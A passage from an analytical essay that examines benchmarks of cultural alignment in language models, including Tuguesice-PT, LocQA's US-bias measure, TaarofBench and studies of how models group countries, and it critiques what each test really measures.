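According to PORTULAN's *gervasio-70b-portuguese-ptpt-decoder-quantized-4bit*, the larger model started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Much of the extra training material was standard tests translated from English, on subjects such as paraphrase and general knowledge. The exception was a selection of Portuguese Wikipedia articles on Portugal's history, society and culture. The University of Lisbon's *Gervásio 8B PTPT* describes similar training for the smaller model, which started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct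 and was also trained on a list of proverbs.

The only material about Portugal listed for Gervásio 70B comes from one of the most widely copied sites on the web, which was almost certainly in Llama's training data already. This fits the results well, because further training on familiar articles might add few facts but make the model more likely to give answers about Portugal when prompted in Portuguese, especially as Brazil dominates the cultural pages in Portuguese web text. The experiment can't show which part of the training had this effect. The translated tests might also have contributed, since they were in European Portuguese.

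The same Lisbon group developed both Gervásio and Tuguesice-PT, so some test questions, or close copies, may have been in the training material. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because a model that had learned the questions and answers should also have beaten Llama when the prompt named Portugal.

General ability is an unlikely explanation too. On the group's live leaderboard, PORTULAN CLARIN's *CLARIN-PT-LDB*, the two 70B models score almost the same on most tests in Portuguese:

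| Test | Gervásio 70B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 82.04 | 81.67 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 58.67 | 61.61 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 45.96 | 45.96 |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist facts) | 16.53 | 15.50 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54.50 | 57.80 |
| Tuguesice-PT | 39.76 | 25.69 |

Gervásio's extra training included material from MMLU, so its score on that test may overstate its ability. On the other general tests in the table, it scores within about 3 points of Llama, so the 14-point gap on Tuguesice-PT reflects something more specific than better general ability. Few other studies of cultural tests can show that their models are so closely matched on general tests, which is a strength of this experiment.

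In the paper accompanying the leaderboard, Silva and colleagues give Gervásio 70B's score on Tuguesice-PT as 30.76%, which would reduce its lead over Llama from 14 points to 5. This must be a misprint, because the test has 327 questions, and 100 correct answers give 30.58% while 101 give 30.89%. The live leaderboard and the model's own page both list 39.76%, which is 130 correct answers.

Outside evidence exists only for the smaller pair, and it suggests that the adaptation had little effect. Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026), in *AMALIA Technical Report*, tested Gervásio 8B and Llama 3.1 8B alongside AMALIA, a European Portuguese model of their own. They come from other Portuguese institutions and wrote several new tests for the purpose:

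| Test | Gervásio 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| National school exams, multiple choice | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| National school exams, open questions on Portuguese | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Portuguese linguistics, including culture-bound meanings | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Choosing the European over the Brazilian word | 30.0 | 38.6 |
| Writing European Portuguese in conversation | 24.7 | 27.8 |

In the word-choice test, for example, one sentence is about buying a ticket at the station, and the model has to complete it with *comboios*, the word for trains in Portugal, instead of the Brazilian *trem*. The test has only 70 sentences, so Gervásio's lower score may be due to chance. In the conversation test, a language model rated how European the Portuguese in the replies was. Both models leaned heavily towards Brazilian Portuguese even though the prompt told them to write as people do in Portugal. AMALIA scored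 above 90, so this test can separate models that differ.

By these measures, Gervásio 8B is no more Portuguese than its base model, so the tiny gaps at 8B are uninformative about the datasets. Nobody has published equivalent tests for the 70B models. Apart from their training history, the main evidence that they differ in any Portuguese trait is Tuguesice-PT. A blind comparison by Portuguese readers would provide evidence that doesn't depend on Tuguesice-PT.

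AMALIA would also make a better test case. Its developers took EuroLLM, a European model, and added 5.8 billion tokens from Portugal's national web archive to the last stage of its pretraining. Simplício and colleagues removed pages with Brazilian addresses, so this material should contain many more facts about Portugal than a selection of Wikipedia articles. The comparison with EuroLLM is imperfect because the two models also differ in their later training. But if AMALIA scored higher on Tuguesice-PT with the country named, the result would show that the dataset can detect added knowledge. If it scored higher only with plain prompts, the difference would again lie in the model's default assumptions.

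### The reply that assuming Portugal is alignment

Branco and colleagues can accept these points about the country-named prompt and still defend their dataset, because they count what a model assumes by default as part of its alignment. Silva and colleagues contrast "What is the capital of Portugal?", which any capable model can answer, with "What is the capital?", to which Lisbon and Brasília are both plausible answers in Portuguese. In their view, the first question tests knowledge and only the second shows which country the model leans towards. From this standpoint, the disappearance of Gervásio's lead doesn't count against the dataset, because naming the country in the prompt removes the need for the default assumption that the dataset is meant to measure.

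This is a reasonable defence of Tuguesice-PT. A Portuguese pupil who asks when the republican revolution took place wants the answer 1910, and Gervásio 70B is more likely than Llama to assume that such questions are about Portugal. If alignment includes a model's default assumptions, Tuguesice-PT measures a part of alignment that BLEnD-PT does not.

The Portuguese experiment is a much weaker defence of the original argument about the web, because it separated two models with questions about encyclopedic facts. Questions that named the country failed to separate the 70B pair, and insiders' questions about a village custom would presumably fail too if they named the country and both models knew the custom. The guideline against naming Portugal may therefore be an improvement, but the experiment provides almost no evidence for the guidelines on whose point of view a question should take.

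The defence also makes the right answer depend on who is asking. Brazil has far more people than Portugal, so Brasília is a sensible guess for a general model asked "What is the capital?" in Portuguese. Longer questions may contain clues, since the guidelines require European vocabulary such as *autocarro* for "bus", where a Brazilian would write *ônibus*. Tuguesice-PT marks a model wrong both for ignoring such a clue and for answering the short question with Brasília, although only the first is clearly a mistake.

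A chatbot that a ministry plans to offer only in Portugal should clearly assume Portugal, but a prompt can also produce this behaviour without adapting the model. Llama 70B answered 207 of the 327 questions with the five-sentence prompt that named the country, while the adapted Gervásio 70B answered 130 without it. Branco and colleagues regard the prompt as external to the model's own capabilities. That distinction matters if the aim is to describe the model, but a chatbot's operator can add such a prompt to every conversation without the user seeing it.

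## Questions that name no country, and tests of more than facts

The best evidence from Tuguesice-PT concerns one country and one pair of models. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tried the same idea on a larger scale. Its dataset, LocQA, has 44 questions in each of 12 languages, and none of them names a country. Asked "What is the national currency?" in Spanish, a model could answer for Spain, Mexico or another country.

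Bilingual annotators supplied LocQA's 2,156 answers, which cover 49 locales. A locale is a country paired with one of its languages, so Canada counts once for English and once for French. Most of the answers are public facts about law, government or the calendar, such as the drinking age or the start of the fiscal year. The guidelines for question writers did not ask for questions that models fail, so LocQA avoids the selection problem that affects CulturalBench and possibly Tuguesice-PT.

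### How LocQA measures an American default

The team, mostly at Google Research, put the questions to 32 models and had another model pick out the answers in each reply. The US bias for a language is

US bias = share of replies that include the US answer − share expected from overlap

The second term accounts for answers that other countries share with the United States. It is the fraction of the language's locales whose own answer matches the American one, averaged over all questions.

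Suppose the test had only four questions in Portuguese, for which LocQA has two locales, Brazil and Portugal. The replies here are invented.

| Question | Locales that share the US answer | Model's reply | Includes the US answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a stop sign | 2 of 2 | An octagon | Yes |
| National currency | 0 of 2 | The euro in Portugal, the real in Brazil, the dollar in the US | Yes |
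| Legal drinking age | 0 of 2 | 18 | No |
| Has the men's football team won the World Cup? | 1 of 2 (Portugal) | Yes, five times | No |

The expected share is 1.5 out of 4, or 37.5%, and the observed share is 50%, so the US bias is 0.125. All of this bias comes from the reply about currency, which is correct for both countries. If the reply had not mentioned the dollar, the bias would be −0.125.

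### What the scores show

Across the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in about 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%, for an average US bias of 0.24. Individual models' scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Each score is based on 484 replies, so chance can't explain a range that wide, even though the same 44 questions recur in every language.

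Much of the bias is harmless, as in the currency example. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. In 8.7%, it gave an answer that fits the United States but only some of the countries where the language is spoken. For example, it answered a question in Spanish about the emergency number with 911, which is correct in Mexico but not in Spain. In 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of the local one. When asked in French when the constitution was signed, for example, one model gave the date of the US Constitution.

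Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning. They gave both versions three neutral examples first, such as a sum, to show the untuned models how to answer. The tuned version had a higher US bias in every family, which they call a "cultural alignment tax", and larger models had more US bias than smaller ones. But tuned models also listed more answers per question, and the increase in listing correlated at 0.95 with the increase in US bias. The tax therefore seems to come mostly from tuned models giving answers from several countries, nearly always including the United States.

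A low score can also mean that a model names few answers. The judging model found no usable answer in 18% of replies overall, and in 51% for one model. Models that named answers more often had higher US bias, with a correlation of 0.80. Counting only replies that contained an answer left the ranking broadly the same (a rank correlation of 0.81), so how often a model names an answer explains some of the differences between models but not most of them.

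A second measure shows which countries models favour within a language. On average, they favoured countries with more speakers, but a population ten times larger raised a locale's score by only about 0.19, on a scale where 1 is neutral. Brazil was among the favoured countries. LocQA's only other Portuguese-speaking locale is Portugal, so models must have favoured Brazil over Portugal, which fits the results of the Portuguese experiment.

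In a control, the team named the locale, for example by writing "Locale: Mexico" before the question. Some models still got at least 30% of the questions wrong, so the models did not all recall these public facts equally well. Among models with more than 70% accuracy, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors. This share can be larger even when a model gives the American answer less often. For example, 3 of 10 errors is 30%, while 4 of 40 is 10%.

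LocQA clearly separates models, but bigger and more polished models score worse, so its ranking partly reverses the order of general ability. There is no independent evidence that the ranking reflects cultural fit. The team checked 80 of the judging model's decisions by hand and agreed with 92% of them, but that validates only the marking. Nobody asked speakers of the 12 languages which replies they would want. The questions are also far from most people's idea of culture. The "leisure and culture" category has three questions, on football, the retirement age and the number of children per family.

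### Whether an ambiguous question has a right answer

The obvious objection to all such tests is that "What is the national currency?" has no single correct answer. A careful assistant might ask which country the user means, or list several. The two datasets treat these replies in opposite ways:

| Reply, in Portuguese | Tuguesice-PT's scoring rule | LocQA's US bias |
|---|---|---|
| The euro | Correct | Not counted as American |
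| The real | Wrong | Not counted as American |
| The euro in Portugal, the real in Brazil, the dollar in the US | Correct | Counted as American |
| Which country do you mean? | Wrong | Not counted as American |

A model that always asks for clarification would score zero on Tuguesice-PT and look better than unbiased on LocQA. Training a model to ask more often could therefore change its score on either test without changing what it assumes about anyone.

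The case for asking is strongest when a wrong guess could do serious harm. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven models about 60 topics, such as unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese, again without naming a country. They point out that immigrants and students abroad often write in the language they find easiest, which may not be that of the country whose rules apply to them. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment benefit in Chinese may get an accurate description of another country's system.

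The results also show that instructions can easily change the default. With no added instructions, the four American models gave a purely American answer to 29% of the English prompts, and most of their other answers were general or compared several countries. When the instructions required a single answer, the figure rose to 70%. Across all seven models, single answers were American for 75% of the English prompts and Chinese for 53% of the Chinese ones. A test that requires a single answer therefore measures a different behaviour from one that allows general or comparative answers, and its scores are weak evidence of how often a model would guess a country in ordinary use.

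Wang and Suresh want models to ask for the location or state which country an answer covers, but they accept that constant questions would annoy people. The reply to the objection is strongest here, because speakers leave out what they consider obvious. Someone in Lisbon who asks what to cook on Christmas Eve does not expect to be asked which country they mean. A chatbot that often declined to answer such questions would be tiresome too. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) left the country out of their questions, and GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of those about cities and 32% of those about names.

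The same study shows that models can often produce the local answer but don't give it by default. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green", which is right for most Japanese pumpkins, when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The Indian writing study found a similar pattern with Sarvam-M, which suggested pizza until its input showed that the writer was Indian. Telling the model where the user lives solves this, but the stories that models wrote were more alike and more stereotyped when the prompt named the country. This is a reason to improve the default answers rather than rely on an operator's hidden prompt to supply the location.

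People also give clues to their culture. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap. Subtler clues may not be enough. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes a chat about a picture of a basket of eggs. The user was named Wei and mentioned a Chinese music service, but Gemini 3.1 still described the quantity as "some", its usual answer. It said "half" when the chat made the Chinese context explicit.

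Even rules for when a model should ask a clarifying question are hard to write. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) instructs a model not to ask when there is a clear conventional default, and not to silently assume the best-known reading. For "What is the capital?" asked in Portuguese, these rules conflict unless someone has decided whether Brasília is the conventional default or only the best-known reading.

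The objection is much weaker when a question contains a clue, such as a word used only in Portugal. A dataset of such questions would measure whether a model infers where the user is from, without anyone having to decide which country should be the default. Researchers could make one from existing material. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) already used a language model to remove the country names from BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, an edit that the Portuguese experiment lacked.

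### Separating language skill from cultural knowledge

Another problem with tests that use language as the clue is that models read some languages badly. Veselovsky and colleagues report their largest gap, 68 points, for a small model in Bengali. The gap is between English questions that name the country and Bengali questions that don't, so some of it must come from the model's weak Bengali.

Zhang and colleagues designed the subtraction in *The Masked Advantage* to remove this effect. As a formula, with each term on the right standing for a model's estimated ability, it is

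knowledge gap = (cultural, local − cultural, English) − (neutral, local − neutral, English)

The units are logits, as in the item response formula. The average model was 0.37 lower in French than in English on neutral questions and 0.42 higher on cultural ones, so the knowledge gap is 0.42 + 0.37 = 0.79. A model that answers 50% of questions correctly in English would answer about 41% correctly in French if the questions are neutral and about 60% if they are cultural.

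Across all 13 languages, models did worse in the local language on neutral questions, by 0.79 on average. The gap was largest for the languages with the fewest resources, at 1.22 for Telugu and Nepali.

The local-language advantage that remained after the subtraction may come from how Zhang and colleagues built the dataset. They wrote the neutral questions in English and translated them into the other languages, while the cultural questions began in the local language and Claude translated them into English. Translation usually loses something, so it would lower local-language scores on the neutral questions and English scores on the cultural ones, and both errors increase the knowledge gap. Leaked questions would also increase it, since a model is more likely to have seen each test in its original language. Native speakers removed the bad translations of the cultural questions, which helps,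 but these two errors alone would produce roughly what the study found, a positive gap in 98% of cases.

Comparisons between models are safer, because every model answered the same translations. The knowledge gap in Chinese was 0.70 larger for models from China than for other models. The difference was 0.60 for models from the United Arab Emirates in Arabic and 0.30 for French models in French. The groups are small, with six, two and three models, and developers may have trained on their own country's exams. Still, the study separates models by origin, using public exam questions whose instructions name the country. This is some of the better evidence that web material can reveal a cultural difference once general ability is accounted for. Origin is the only outside sign that these models differ, since no local readers judged them.

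### Persian politeness

A model could know every fact in these datasets and still respond as a foreigner would. At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying, because the offer is *taarof*, a Persian form of ritual politeness. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents TaarofBench, which has 450 role-play scenarios of this kind. In 70% of them an Iranian would expect taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place, so a model can't succeed by refusing every offer.

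The rules of taarof are on the web, since the team took them from 15 published sources, including an online guide to cultures. But the five models responded properly to only 34–42% of the scenarios that called for taarof, compared with 76–93% of those that didn't. A general classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's responses as polite, although only 42% were what an Iranian would expect.

Unlike most cultural datasets, TaarofBench includes a comparison of people known to differ in their familiarity with Iranian manners. Native Persian speakers scored 82% on the taarof scenarios, people who grew up with Persian as a heritage language scored 60%, and non-Iranians scored 42%. The three groups were much closer on the other scenarios, at 91%, 87% and 82%. The figures are rough, with 11 people in each group, but a test of this familiarity should produce that order. Branco and colleagues consider the subject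 too narrow to represent a culture and the models' low scores unsurprising. Both points are fair, but neither weakens this evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure.

Its ranking of models is less convincing. The two smallest models came first in English, which would be a striking reversal of general ability, but changing the prompt undoes it:

| Taarof expected | English, Iran named | English, no country | Persian |
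|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7% | 30.0% | 54.5% |
| Dorna (Llama 3 8B adapted to Persian) | 40.7% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.6% | Little change | 68.6% |

There are about 315 of these scenarios, so the margin of error on a gap between two models is 7 or 8 points. None of the gaps in English is clearly real. In Persian, the much larger DeepSeek is far ahead, as one would expect from its general ability.

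Llama and Dorna, another matched pair, show a weaker version of the Portuguese pattern. They score about the same when the prompt names Iran, and Dorna, the adapted model, leads by 6 points when it doesn't. That lead is within the margin of error. The usual objection also applies, because an English scenario that never mentions Iran gives no reason to expect taarof.

Sadr and colleagues also ran what amounts to a positive control by training Llama 3 on some of the scenarios and testing it on others. The more effective of two training methods raised its score on 78 new taarof scenarios from 37% to 79%, close to native speakers' score, without lowering its score on 27 scenarios without taarof. TaarofBench scores evidently improve with training in the norm. But the new scenarios came from the same set and followed the same rules, so the model may have learned those rules without becoming more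 Iranian in other ways. All five models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

Testing how models apply their knowledge may not change their ranking, either. In *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026) gave seven small models 100 factual questions on Iran and 53 that required them to apply a custom or superstition. Every model did worse on the second set, by 21 points on average, but the ranking hardly changed. The same two models did best on both sets, and the same model did worst.

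They also wrote pairs of statements in which a person either follows a custom or breaks it, for example by standing up or staying seated when elders arrive. Here a newer Llama and its Persian adaptation differed enormously:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Dorna2 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 80% | 73% |
| Applying customs | 53% | 54% |
| Accepts correct behaviour | 63% | 91% |
| Rejects violations | 73% | 30% |

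Taken alone, the third row would suggest that adaptation had worked very well, and the fourth that it had failed badly. Averaged over both, Llama scores 68% and Dorna2 about 60%. Dorna2 had mostly become more likely to answer yes, so even a 43-point gap between a matched pair can reflect an answering habit.

### How models group countries

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests whether a model has a realistic picture of how much countries resemble one another, without using correct answers at all. The idea follows *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), which argued that a system should understand that customs vary, since it will always have users whose culture it knows little about.

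The study asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries in nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. For each country, it recorded the probability a model gave to every possible answer, and used these probabilities to compute how similar each pair of countries was. It summarized the resulting map with two numbers, the count of distinct patterns and the degree of agreement among countries. Currency should have many patterns and little agreement, while religion should have a few patterns, each shared by a block of countries.

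For comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that Llama 8B matched the human ranking best, ahead of its 70B version. Two sizes of Gemma scored about the same. Newer instruction-tuned models did better than older ones, but size made no consistent difference, so the models' order on this test differs from their order in general ability.

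The human ranking is a weak standard, however, because it has only nine items and records people's guesses about countries they mostly don't know. All eight models treated food like currency, as if each country's cooking were entirely its own. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn national dishes as stereotyped labels. But the people surveyed also placed national dishes near currency, and they weren't asked which countries share ingredients or ways of cooking.

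The two numbers also don't depend on which country is which. If a model swapped Portugal and Peru in every answer, the map would have the same number of patterns and the same level of agreement. A model could therefore score perfectly and be wrong about every country in the test. This doesn't matter if the aim is to measure a general grasp of cultural variation, but a ministry can't use the score to judge whether a model suits Portugal.

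The study has some outside evidence for its ranking. Six of the models recommended recipes to simulated users based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. Across 1,200 conversations, the Llama models, which had matched the human ranking well, asked better questions and suggested more fitting recipes, while the Gemma models did worse. An automated judge scored the models, and seven of the volunteers ranked a sample similarly. But with only six models from a few families, any other difference between Llama and Gemma could explain the result. The volunteers also found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés.

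Dixit and Dev (2026) asked people in nine countries open questions about what matters in their own culture, turned the answers into a list of weights for each country, and compared these with what models emphasise when they write about that culture. This standard comes closer to Branco and colleagues' definition, in which the group decides what belongs to its culture. The test also doesn't depend on finding facts missing from the web, because a model that can name every festival in a country may still write mainly about the ones tourists attend.
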